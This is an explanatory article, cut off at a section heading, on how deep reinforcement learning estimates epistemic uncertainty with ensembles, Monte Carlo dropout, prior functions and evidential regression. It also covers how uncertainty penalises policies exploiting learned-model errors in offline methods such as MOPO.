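# Epistemic uncertainty estimates in deep reinforcement learning: how they are made, how they penalise policies and models, and how far they can be trusted

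## What epistemic uncertainty is and why a learning agent needs to estimate it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that earn it as much reward as possible over time. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks make the agent's predictions. One network may predict how the world will respond to an action, and another may predict how much reward the action will bring in the long run. These networks learn from limited data, and they make errors on some inputs because the data contained nothing similar. Researchers call this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Many methods try to estimate it and steer the agent away from places where it is high, to guard against a problem that arises whenever an agent optimises against its own predictions.

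An optimiser chooses its own inputs, and by searching for high predicted values it tends to select inputs that the model overestimates. An image classifier's inputs come from outside, so the ones it gets wrong turn up more or less at random. Suppose a learned model scores 1,000 plans that all have a true value of zero, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A random plan has a predicted value of zero on average, but the highest-scoring plan has a predicted value of about 3.2, all of it error. Searching more plans would raise this figure. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists two related limits of learned models: training minimises prediction error, which is not the agent's objective, and the agent can exploit the errors that remain, sometimes with catastrophic results.

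### Values and the Bellman update

At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, which may be random. The return is the sum of the rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The value function, or Q-function, gives the expected return after taking a given action in a given state. The critic is the network that estimates this function.

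For example, a warehouse robot in an aisle might get a reward of −1 for the energy it uses driving forward to a loading dock, and a reward of 10 for unloading there, which ends the task. With a discount factor γ = 0.9, driving forward is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. No single reward in the robot's data equals 8, so the critic has to estimate this value using the Bellman update, which moves an estimate towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the critic currently estimates 6 for driving forward and 10 for unloading, the target is 8, and an update that goes halfway raises the 6 to 7.

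The update computes one estimate from another, so errors spread between them. Suppose the robot could also reverse at speed out of the dock, which it never does in its data. The true value is −5, because it would hit a shelf, but the critic extrapolates a value of 20. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that assumes the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value at the next state, now computes −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17 for driving forward, which carries the error one state back. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that a policy that can produce actions with wrongly inflated values will learn to produce them, because training rewards it for choosing actions with high estimated values.

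### Learning online, offline and inside a model

In online learning, further interaction tends to correct the mistake. The robot reverses, hits the shelf and receives its −5, and the critic lowers its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner cannot make this correction because it gets a fixed dataset, collected by some other policy, and cannot try anything out until training is over. Offline learning is useful in medicine, where hospitals hold records of past treatments but nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that algorithms able to reuse old data could in theory run on such a dataset unchanged, but often fail in practice because their designers relied on further interaction to correct bad behaviour.

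Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the failure in 2019 by training soft actor-critic, a common online algorithm, on fixed data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The return first improved and then fell sharply as training went on. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, so Levine and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary overfitting. They attribute it to distributional shift, in which the critic trains on one set of actions and then has to evaluate another.

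Distribution shift can cause mistakes even when the policy isn't searching for actions with high estimated values. Suppose a policy learns by copying optimal actions and errs at a rate e on the states in its data. Over a task of T steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as T²e, because one mistake can carry the policy into unfamiliar states where it keeps making mistakes. If the learner can instead go online, visiting new states with its own policy and getting the correct action for each, the bound grows only as Te. With e = 1% and T = 100, and ignoring a constant factor, the bound is 1 mistake online and 100 offline. The offline bound guarantees nothing, because the task has only 100 steps.

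Model-based methods instead train a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state (and often the reward) from the current state and action. The agent can then plan inside the model or train on rollouts, the simulated trajectories that its policy produces there. This reduces the amount of real experience the agent needs, but it also lets the optimiser exploit the model's errors. *RENEW* (2026) defines this problem, usually called model exploitation, as a policy finding transitions that the model misestimates and using them to reach high returns that do not carry over to the real environment.

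A better model can still have this problem. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) call a learned model exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from reality. For finite sets of states and actions, and any set of policies rich enough to allow small adjustments in every direction, they prove that every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or all policies are equally good in either the model or reality. Considering only near-optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

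That is an existence result, and weaker than it may sound. It does not say that training will end on the wrong policy of the pair, and a misranking by a tiny margin does no harm. So Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask how far ahead an agent can plan before a misranking larger than some tolerance ε becomes possible. With rewards between 0 and 1, and with δ as the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any set of next states, the safe horizon is

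H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

where the horizon means 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that count. For δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of one unit of return, H is 11 steps. To get to 101 steps, δ has to fall to 0.0001. Planning about ten times as far takes a model a hundred times as accurate.

Experiments are consistent with a risk of model exploitation that depends on the horizon. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) compared a policy's returns in the model and in the real environment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They were surprised to find the two highly correlated, and concluded that a policy may not exploit the model at all if rollouts are short enough. In their tests, 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small gaps between predicted and actual returns on another simulated task, Acrobot Swingup,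 and credits the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. Each result covers one task, and the Hopper agent could keep collecting real data, so neither is strong evidence about a learner confined to a fixed dataset.

Short rollouts can also make decisions short-sighted, as Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) point out in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*. In the bound they use, the amount by which the model can overstate the return depends on the horizon and on the worst model error within the region where the agent uses the model. The agent can therefore keep a long horizon and use the model in a smaller region instead. Choosing that region requires knowing where the model is wrong, which nobody can measure directly without the real dynamics, so the agent uses epistemic uncertainty as a substitute.

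### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose someone has tossed one coin a million times and found it fair, while nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which may be biased either way. The sensible prediction for the next toss of either coin is a 50% chance of heads, so the prediction alone does not distinguish the two cases. But another thousand tosses of each coin would barely change the prediction for the first, while they might change the prediction for the second a lot.

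*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, and no further information removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and information can in principle reduce it, though slowly. For coin tosses, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that no estimator's error shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses. For a fair coin, the standard error of the estimated probability of heads is 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000.

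An agent that maximises expected return has reason to distrust its estimates only when the uncertainty is epistemic. If the robot has good data showing that its wheels slip one time in ten on a certain ramp, the expected return already accounts for the slips, and an extra deduction would make it avoid a risk it has estimated correctly. On a ramp absent from its data, the expected return itself is unreliable. Neural networks do not normally output a measure of epistemic uncertainty, so researchers estimate it indirectly, most often from the disagreement among several separately trained networks (a deep ensemble) or among repeated predictions from one network with units randomly removed each time (Monte Carlo dropout).

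The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes of points overlap when the learner is given one feature but separate cleanly when it is given two. Similarly, a drone must treat gusts as chance unless it has a wind gauge, which lets it learn their effect. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also divide epistemic uncertainty into doubt about whether the chosen type of model can fit the process at all and doubt about whether the data suffice to find the best model of that type. More data helps only with the second, and several networks that are too simple can agree on the same wrong answer. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore require the network to have enough capacity to represent the real dynamics when they use uncertainty as a stand-in for error.

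An agent may be uncertain about the dynamics (where an action leads), the reward (what the outcome is worth) or the value (the total reward from there on), and an uncertainty estimate for one can't be converted into an estimate for another. If an unmapped door leads to one of two rooms, each worth 10 to the robot, its dynamics model is very uncertain but its value estimate need not be. Near a staircase, a few centimetres of uncertainty about position can make the return very uncertain, because the robot might fall and be wrecked. The critic, which estimates value, is also harder to check than the dynamics model, because it trains towards targets built from its own estimates, while the dynamics model trains on next states recorded in the data.

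Uncertainty about rewards is also distinct from uncertainty about dynamics. Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider a reward that depends only on the action, and two policies that each repeat a single action forever. An error about the reward can then reverse which policy is better, while no error about the dynamics can. Reward errors become a practical concern when a trained network produces the reward, as often happens in the training of language models.

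### Exploring or staying safe

In the dock example, the critic's value estimates are 20 for reversing and 10 for unloading. Suppose the uncertainty in these estimates is 12 for reversing and 1 for unloading. An agent that adds the uncertainty to the value compares 32 with 11 and reverses, while an agent that subtracts it compares 8 with 9 and unloads.

Both are sensible in different circumstances. The first agent is optimistic, meaning that it explores where it is uncertain. E³ and R-Max, two algorithms from 2002, explore on this principle. It works for an online learner because the bad reversal causes one collision and provides the missing data. The second agent is pessimistic, meaning that it acts on a low estimate of return instead of the average one. This is safer for an offline learner because any error that survives training remains in the finished policy. MOReL, a method from 2020,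 applies pessimism to a dynamics model by sending the agent to a dead-end state wherever uncertainty is high.

An uncertainty estimate can be good enough for exploration but too poor to use as a penalty. Levine and colleagues explain that exploration only needs the range of plausible values to include good behaviour, even if it also includes a lot of bad behaviour. Pessimism needs the range to show how far each estimate can be trusted. If the range is too wide, the agent avoids actions that would have earned high rewards, and if it is too narrow, the agent still exploits errors. In 2020 they judged that methods with no explicit uncertainty estimate seemed to do better offline. Some of these methods keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data, and others directly lower the values of unfamiliar actions.

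An uncertainty penalty subtracts λu from a reward or a value, where u is the estimated uncertainty and λ is a weight the designer picks. For this to work, u has to be larger where the predictions are worse. Had the estimates been 1 for reversing and 5 for unloading, the robot would compare 20 − λ with 10 − 5λ, and no positive λ would put unloading ahead. The size of u also has to be comparable with the reward. Estimates of 3 for reversing and 1 for unloading are in the right order, but at λ = 1 the robot still reverses, because reversing scores 17 and unloading 9. Unloading comes out ahead only when λ is above 5.

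Online, one could find that λ by trial, but offline, trials are unavailable. The same λ also has to serve for every state and action, so no single value can correct a u that is too small in one place and too large in another. Setting λ high to be safe risks excessive pessimism, which Levine and colleagues suspected was among the bigger obstacles to better results. Prudencio and colleagues still list adjusting the degree of conservatism as an open problem.

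### The D4RL benchmark

Most comparisons of these methods use D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, many of them from simulated robots such as HalfCheetah and Hopper. According to *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024), the "random" datasets come from a random policy and the "medium" ones from a policy whose training was stopped early. The "medium-replay" datasets contain the experience collected while training a policy to the medium level, and the "medium-expert" ones contain equal parts medium and expert data.

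Fu and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, put all results on one scale:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A policy that acts uniformly at random scores 0 and an expert for the task scores 100, but scores above 100 are possible. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reference returns as −280.18 and 12,135.0. A policy with an average return of 6,000 scores 50.6, and one point on the scale is worth about 124 units of return. In the 2020 tests, the algorithms did about as well on the medium-expert datasets for these robots as on the medium ones, except for Hopper, even though half of the medium-expert data came from an expert.

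The score measures only how well the finished policy performs, so a method can score well with a poor uncertainty estimate, for instance because a heavy penalty happens to keep the policy close to its training data.

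## How neural networks are made to report what they do not know

Most methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from the spread of several predictions for the same input. They differ in how they produce these predictions, and this determines what the spread means.

### Deep ensembles

The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Each network in the ensemble has two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², which together describe a normal (Gaussian) distribution over the answer. For an observed value y, training minimises

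½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Predicting a larger variance reduces the second term for a given error but increases the first. With an error of 3, a predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 4.5 and a variance of 9 gives about 1.6. With no error, the loss is about 1.1 higher at a variance of 9 than at 1. The loss is therefore lowest when σ² matches the network's typical squared error around that input, so σ² estimates the aleatoric uncertainty.

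The designer trains several such networks, five by default, on the whole dataset, each with different random starting weights and the data in a different random order. An older technique, the bootstrap, trains each network on its own sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the bootstrap made their results worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling gave enough variety. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one, but they can be trained and run in parallel.

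At prediction time, the law of total variance combines the outputs:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

Suppose three ensemble members predict means of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0, each with a noise variance of 0.1. The ensemble's prediction is the average, 1.4. The means differ from it by −0.4, −0.2 and 0.6. The average of the squared differences, about 0.187, is the ensemble disagreement, which serves as the epistemic estimate. Adding the noise variance of 0.1 gives a total variance of about 0.287.

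An estimate from only three members is rough. Had the third member predicted 1.4 instead of 2.0, the disagreement would have been about 0.027, a seventh as large. Dividing the sum of squares by 2 instead of 3, as statisticians often do with small samples, raises the original estimate from 0.187 to 0.28. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also judged their ensembles mainly on the total predictive distribution, for example by the probability it gave to test data. Good results on that measure do not show that the disagreement, which is the part an offline agent needs, is itself the right size.

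### What ensemble disagreement measures

Nothing in this training method pushes the ensemble members' predictions apart. The loss covers only inputs in the data, where all the members train towards the same targets. On other inputs, their predictions depend on the starting weights, the architecture and the training algorithm, and networks that share an architecture and an algorithm may extrapolate in the same way. If five critics all extrapolate a value of 20 for reversing out of the dock when the true value is −5, each has an error of 25, but their disagreement is zero. Disagreement can also fall as the networks get larger.

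Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) demonstrated this failure in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training small networks on eleven points. The inputs ran from −1 to 1, and the target was zero everywhere except at the right-hand end. A plain ensemble fitted the points and had almost no spread, even far outside the data. A bootstrapped ensemble had a wide spread to the right, where the resampled datasets could differ, but almost none to the left, where every resampled dataset contained only zeros. By the same logic, if an agent has only ever received rewards of zero, all its networks will predict zero, however many it trains.

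Disagreement among an ensemble's networks is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, start from the Bayesian definition of it. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the model's parameters, and updates it with data to get a posterior. The epistemic uncertainty of a prediction is how much we would expect learning the true parameters to reduce our uncertainty about the outcome. For classification, this equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If two equally plausible models give a coin a 90% and a 10% chance of heads, their average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both models give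 50%, it is zero.

Nobody can compute the posterior of a large neural network exactly, so Jain and Bates use the bootstrap. They retrain the network on many randomly reweighted copies of the data and compare the predictions to estimate uncertainty. They prove that this estimate approaches the Bayesian one as the dataset grows, provided that the model can represent the true process and some technical conditions hold. With neural networks, the retrained models differ both because the data weights changed and because training is random. A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed, so its members differ only because training is random.

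Jain and Bates measured both parts on four classification tasks, two with photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), one with images of skin lesions and one with news articles. The part due to the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to training randomness. The deep ensemble's estimate was 0.83 to 0.94 times as large as the training part, and ranked the test examples in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. Together, these ratios imply that the ensemble's estimate is very roughly 54% to 78% of the full bootstrap estimate.

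This is a reasonable explanation of why ensembles work well on such tasks, but it covers only classification, and Jain and Bates concede that their assumptions about the model are doubtful for deep networks. On this explanation, disagreement also fits poorly with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more data would reduce. Jain and Bates suggest that practitioners who want to reduce their uncertainty may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data. An offline agent should still avoid relying on predictions that change with the random seed.

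### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a technique for reducing overfitting. At each training step, it sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate. Users normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015). They passed the same input through the network many times, with different units dropped each time, and used the average output as the prediction. Their uncertainty estimate was the variance of the outputs plus a constant for the noise in the data.

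The method needs only one trained network and works on existing networks that use dropout. The repeated passes take extra computation, but they can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani also gave the spread of the predictions a Bayesian interpretation. Removing units at random amounts to drawing the network's weights at random, and they showed that dropout training fits this distribution of weights to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that treats the unknown function as random, and with common settings its uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

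"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" tested the effect of leaving dropout on during prediction, using about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. With dropout turned off for prediction, as is usual, a network confidently predicted an implausible value far beyond the training data. With dropout left on, the same network's prediction was still implausible but had a wide band of uncertainty. That network used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. For a network with tanh units, whose outputs level off, the plot draws the band at eight standard deviations instead of two.

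### The dispute over dropout

Osband argued in a 2016 note that the spread of predictions under dropout is a poor approximation to a posterior, and the 2018 paper corrects and extends the argument. A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. But if the dropout rate is fixed and the training objective is an average loss plus a fixed regulariser, copying every example a thousand times changes neither the best weights nor the spread. Osband and colleagues call this result somewhat contrived and add a small example that does not depend on copying.

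Suppose a model estimates the average of some numbers using d weights, and its prediction is the sum of the weights that dropout leaves in. Dropout keeps each weight with probability p. With no regulariser, training sets every weight to ȳ / (1 + p(d − 1)), where ȳ is the average of the data. If d = 9, p = 0.5 and ȳ = 10, each weight is 10/5 = 2, the prediction averages 9 × 0.5 × 2 = 9, and its standard deviation is 2 × √(9 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3. The estimate is therefore 9 ± 3 whether the model has seen ten observations or a million with the same average. By contrast, if single observations have a standard deviation of 3, the true standard error falls from 0.3 after 100 observations to 0.03 after 10,000.

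In the example, the spread is also always a third of the prediction, so data that averaged zero would give zero uncertainty, even after a single observation. An agent that subtracted this spread from its values would penalise large values more than small ones, regardless of the evidence for either.

Osband and colleagues also analysed an agent that chooses between two slot machines, one slightly better than the other, by drawing one dropout prediction for each and playing the machine with the higher prediction. The chance that the worse machine gets the higher prediction never falls below some fixed amount, so the agent's losses grow in proportion to the number of plays. With a better approximation to the posterior, they grow only with the logarithm of that number.

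One reply is to let the network learn its dropout probabilities during training instead of fixing them. *Concrete Dropout* (2017), by Gal, Hron and Kendall, does this, reports better calibration, and thanks Osband for discussions that led to the work. In the nine-weight example, raising the probability of keeping a weight from 50% to 99% would cut the spread from a third of the prediction to about a thirtieth, so a network that learns the rate could in principle reduce the spread as it gets more data. Osband and colleagues accepted that learning the rate improves the approximation to the posterior, but noted that there is no guarantee about how fast the approximation converges or how far it is from the exact posterior.

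Other methods set the dropout rate through a separate procedure. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) uses a simpler one that does not rely on the Bayesian derivation. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) recommends search algorithms, on the grounds that dropout is less well calibrated than ensembles largely because it depends so much on the rate. In *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, Verdoja and Kyrki (2020) also observe that the quality of the estimates depends on parameters that the user has to calibrate. This tuning is easier with test data that resemble the inputs the network will face, but an offline agent usually lacks such data for the unfamiliar actions it most needs to judge.

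Whether MC dropout is Bayesian is also disputed. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) points out that dropout can only produce a finite set of weight settings. With two weights, each either kept or dropped, there are four possible settings, and the method gives zero probability to all others. The resulting distribution has several separate peaks even when the true posterior has one. This is a fair objection to the theory, but the method might still be useful in practice if its estimates are more uncertain where data are scarce.

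An offline learner needs the spread of a network's predictions to be larger at inputs the data missed than at inputs they cover. This matters more to it than whether the spread shrinks over time, because its dataset never grows. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They generated data from a known curve, left out all inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, and trained on 15, 50 or 150 points outside that gap. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from an approximate posterior.

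The uncertainty of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network rose inside the gap in the data and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network's uncertainty stayed roughly constant across the whole range, and was sometimes lower away from the data than near them. Its average prediction varied from seed to seed, but its uncertainty was flat every time. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the middle of the data, dropout gave the same variance inside the hole as outside, although its errors inside were large. The dropout network had 10,000 training points in this version and the Gaussian process had 500, so scarce data cannot explain the difference.

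When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different seeds, the spread widened in the gap and at the ends. It came closer still to the Bayesian shape when they trained the networks without dropout. The useful signal in that test came from the differences between seeds, as in an ordinary deep ensemble. Getting that signal requires training several networks, which loses the saving in computation that made dropout attractive.

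These are toy problems with small networks, and Djupskås and colleagues write that further experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject the method. They tuned their settings once and then held them fixed, so the study does not test learned rates. Learning the rate would not obviously help, because one rate applies to every input. Changing it can widen or narrow the spread overall, but cannot by itself widen the spread only in the gap.

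The carbon dioxide result may be compatible with this finding, although it appears to contradict it. Far from the data, the output of a ReLU network tends to keep growing in a straight line. If the dropout spread grows roughly with the output, as in the nine-weight example, the band widens there but not in a gap within the data. This would also fit the narrow band of the tanh network, whose outputs level off. If this explanation is right, dropout can detect extrapolation far from the data and still miss extrapolation closer to it, which a policy confined to simulated robot movement probably encounters often.

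### Adding a fixed random network

Osband and colleagues proposed building the missing disagreement into the ensemble. Each member is the sum of an ordinary trainable network and a prior function, which is a network with random weights that never change. For each member, the designer draws a new prior function, perturbs the data by resampling or adding noise, and trains the sum to fit the perturbed data. The members' predictions, which include the prior functions, then give a mean and a spread as before.

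Suppose the target at some input in the data is 5, and the prior functions of two members output 2 and −1 there. Training pushes the trainable networks towards 3 and 6, so that both sums equal 5 and the disagreement vanishes. At an input far from the data, the prior functions output −3 and 4. If the trainable networks still output 3 and 6, the sums are 0 and 10, so the members disagree because training cancelled the random part only where there were data.

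For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this procedure gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. In 2018 Osband and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 networks on puzzles in which only one sequence of moves earns the reward and the number of possible sequences doubles with each extra step. Ensembles without prior functions did better than random exploration, but only the ensemble with prior functions kept succeeding as the puzzles grew. It was also the only method they tried that earned any positive reward on a version of cartpole in which the agent must swing up a hanging pole and balance it. Both experiments test exploration, which does not need as good an uncertainty estimate as pessimism does.

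The designer partly chooses the size of the spread. Multiplying the prior functions by ten makes the ensemble members disagree ten times as much before training. In the cartpole test, a scale that was too small led the agent to settle early for doing nothing, while the effect of a larger scale took longer to train away. In offline learning, the designer cannot tune this scale or the penalty weight λ by trial and error.

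Ensembles with prior functions still require a lot of computation because many networks must be trained. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) reduces this computation with a more general construction. An epistemic neural network takes the usual input x and a random number or vector z, called the epistemic index. Variation in the prediction as z changes represents epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble is the special case in which z selects a member network.

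The index lets a single network distinguish the two coins of the earlier example. A network that gives heads a probability of 0.5 for every z represents a coin known to be fair, and it gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.25. A network that gives heads a probability of 1 for half the values of z, and 0 for the other half, represents a coin that has either two heads or two tails. Averaged over z, it also gives heads a probability of 0.5 on one toss, but it gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.5 rather than 0.25, because the same z applies to both tosses. Osband and colleagues therefore judge uncertainty by how good such joint predictions are. They prove that a network can do well on single predictions and still lead to decisions no better than guessing.

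Their main design, the epinet, is a small network attached to a large one. It takes z and some of the large network's internal features as input and adds its output to the large network's prediction. The epinet has a trainable part and a fixed random part, so the cancelling works as it does in the ensemble with prior functions. The large network processes each input only once, and the epinet can then run for many values of z. On ImageNet, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, using less computation than an ensemble of two. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that the advantage in joint prediction also holds on shifted data.

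All of these designs depend on the fixed part being hard for the trained part to cancel in regions without data, and a random network may be too easy to cancel there. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) compared three estimators on a regression task with separate clusters of training points. A plain ensemble of ten networks lost its uncertainty in the gaps between clusters, and so did an epistemic neural network whose fixed part was a random ReLU network, the usual choice.

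Diaz-Bone and colleagues attribute this to such a random network being close to a straight line over the range of the data. If the fixed part is 2x, the trainable part learns −2x on the clusters and most likely continues as −2x between them, cancelling the fixed part in the gap too. The researchers replaced the random network with a sum of cosine waves of random frequencies. The shape of a wave in the gap is hard to infer from the clusters on either side, so the trainable part cannot cancel it there, and the uncertainty grew with distance from the data as intended.

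The designer has to choose how quickly the waves vary. If they vary too slowly, the original problem returns, and if they vary too fast, the uncertainty will be high even close to a training point. Diaz-Bone and colleagues recommend the cosine version for inputs where straight-line distance is a sensible measure of similarity. This may be true of a robot's joint angles and speeds, but it is harder to defend for raw camera images.

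### Evidential regression

Evidential regression estimates uncertainty from a single pass through one network. The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over the possible means and variances of the answer. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to pick out uncertain experiences for an agent to train on more often. The prediction is γ, the aleatoric uncertainty is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic uncertainty is the aleatoric uncertainty divided by ν, so ν behaves like a count of the observations behind the prediction. The main objection is that the data cannot determine ν. In the likelihood that the network trains on, ν and β appear only in the combination β(1 + ν)/ν, so different pairs can fit equally well. With α = 2, setting ν = 1 and β = 1 gives an aleatoric and an epistemic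 uncertainty of 1 each, while ν = 9 and β = 1.8 gives 1.8 and 0.2, with the same total and the same likelihood. In practice, the split depends on an extra term in the loss, which penalises a high ν in proportion to the size of the error and whose form the designer chooses. This term acts only on training examples, so at an unfamiliar input the network extrapolates ν in the same way as it extrapolates the prediction.

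## Penalising or cutting off simulated experience where the model is unsure

Most agents that learn a dynamics model and track its uncertainty use a deep ensemble. Where the networks disagree, the agent can subtract a penalty from the simulated reward, or it can end the rollout. Both approaches grew out of PETS and MBPO, two online learning methods that use an ensemble but do not penalise uncertainty.

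### Learning from an ensemble of models

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced PETS in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. PETS trains five networks, each on its own bootstrap sample of the agent's experience, to predict a mean and a variance for the next state. To score a sequence of actions, it simulates the sequence many times from the current state and averages the total reward. At each simulated step, it draws the next state from one network's normal distribution. One version picks a network at random for every step, and another keeps the same network for the whole simulation. PETS searches for the sequence with the highest score, carries out only the first action, observes what happens and plans again, which engineers call model predictive control.

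Averaging over the ensemble gives some protection against model exploitation. Suppose one network in five wrongly predicts a return of 100 for a plan, and the other four predict 0. The plan scores 20, so it loses to a plan for which all five networks predict 30. An agent with only the mistaken network would have chosen the bad plan. But if that network had predicted 200, the bad plan would have scored 40 and won. On HalfCheetah, Chua and colleagues report that PETS needed an eighth of the data that soft actor-critic did.

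PETS has to repeat its search at every step, even after training ends. MBPO, the algorithm that *When to Trust Your Model* introduced, trains a policy instead. It starts from a random state in the agent's real experience, runs the current policy inside the model for a few steps, and stores the simulated steps. Soft actor-critic then trains on a mixture of real and simulated steps. A five-step rollout that starts 700 steps into a real run needs the model to be accurate for five steps, not 705, so short rollouts can cover a long task. Even single-step rollouts gave a clear benefit in the 2019 tests.

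Simulated steps also come from the current policy, whereas much of the recorded experience comes from older ones. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) counts this as an advantage of simulated rollouts, but notes that longer rollouts can take the simulated data further from the real data.

In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) ran MBPO offline on fixed D4RL datasets. On the HalfCheetah medium-replay data, MBPO scored 47.3, while soft actor-critic alone scored −2.4. On the Hopper medium data, MBPO scored only 4.9, while a policy that copied the actions in the data scored 29.0. They concluded that learned models suit offline learning but need a safeguard for predictions outside the data, and proposed a penalty.

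### The bound behind MOPO

The argument for the penalty starts from an exact formula for how far a model misjudges a policy. Consider a run that follows the model for its first j steps and reality from then on. With j = 0, its expected return is the policy's true return, and as j grows it approaches the policy's return in the model. Raising j by one replaces a single real transition with a simulated one. This changes the expected return by γ^(j+1) times the average of G(s, a), where s and a are the state and action at step j and

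G(s, a) = average true value of the next state under the model − average true value of the next state in reality

Adding up the changes for every j gives

model return − true return = γ × (G₀ + γG₁ + γ²G₂ + …)

where G₀, G₁ and so on are the averages of G at each step of rollouts in the model.

Suppose the warehouse robot's model predicts that driving forward always leads to the dock, where unloading is worth 10. In reality, a pallet blocks the aisle one time in five, and being stuck there is worth 0. The next state is really worth 8 on average, so G is 10 − 8 = 2, and with γ = 0.9 the model should overestimate the return by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Calculating the returns directly gives the same difference, since driving forward is worth 8 in the model, as before, and −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 in reality.

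The agent cannot compute G, because it knows neither the true dynamics nor the true values, but it can limit how large G could be. If the rewards span a range R, the values span at most R/(1 − γ). As in the safe-horizon formula, let δ(s, a) measure the gap between the model's probabilities and the real ones, here for a single state and action. Then the size of G is at most δR/(1 − γ). Now suppose the agent has an uncertainty estimate u(s, a) that is never smaller than δ(s, a). Setting λ = γR/(1 − γ) gives

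true return ≥ expected discounted sum of (r − λu) over rollouts in the model

An agent that trains on r − λu instead of r is therefore maximising a figure that its true return cannot fall below.

The policy MOPO finds is also not much worse than any policy that stays where the model is accurate. If a policy has a true return of 100 and a total discounted penalty of 10, the model can underestimate its return by at most 10, so it earns at least 90 in the model and at least 80 after the penalty. The highest penalised return is therefore at least 80, and the policy that achieves it has a true return at least that high. In general, this policy's true return falls short of any other policy's by at most twice the other policy's total penalty. The policy that collected the data should have a small penalty because the model was trained on that data, so MOPO should do at least about as well as that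 policy.

This bound can be very loose. In the pallet example δ is 0.2. If the two possible next states are known to differ in value by only 10, λ can be set to 9, and the penalty of 1.8 exactly cancels the overestimate. If all that is known is that rewards lie between −1 and 10, λ has to allow for values that span 110, so it rises to 99 and the penalty to 19.8, which is more than any reward in the task. Yu and colleagues also give a version in which the penalty depends on how far apart the predicted and real next states are. It requires a limit on how sharply the value changes between neighbouring states, which they say is generally impossible to verify.

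### What MOPO penalises in practice

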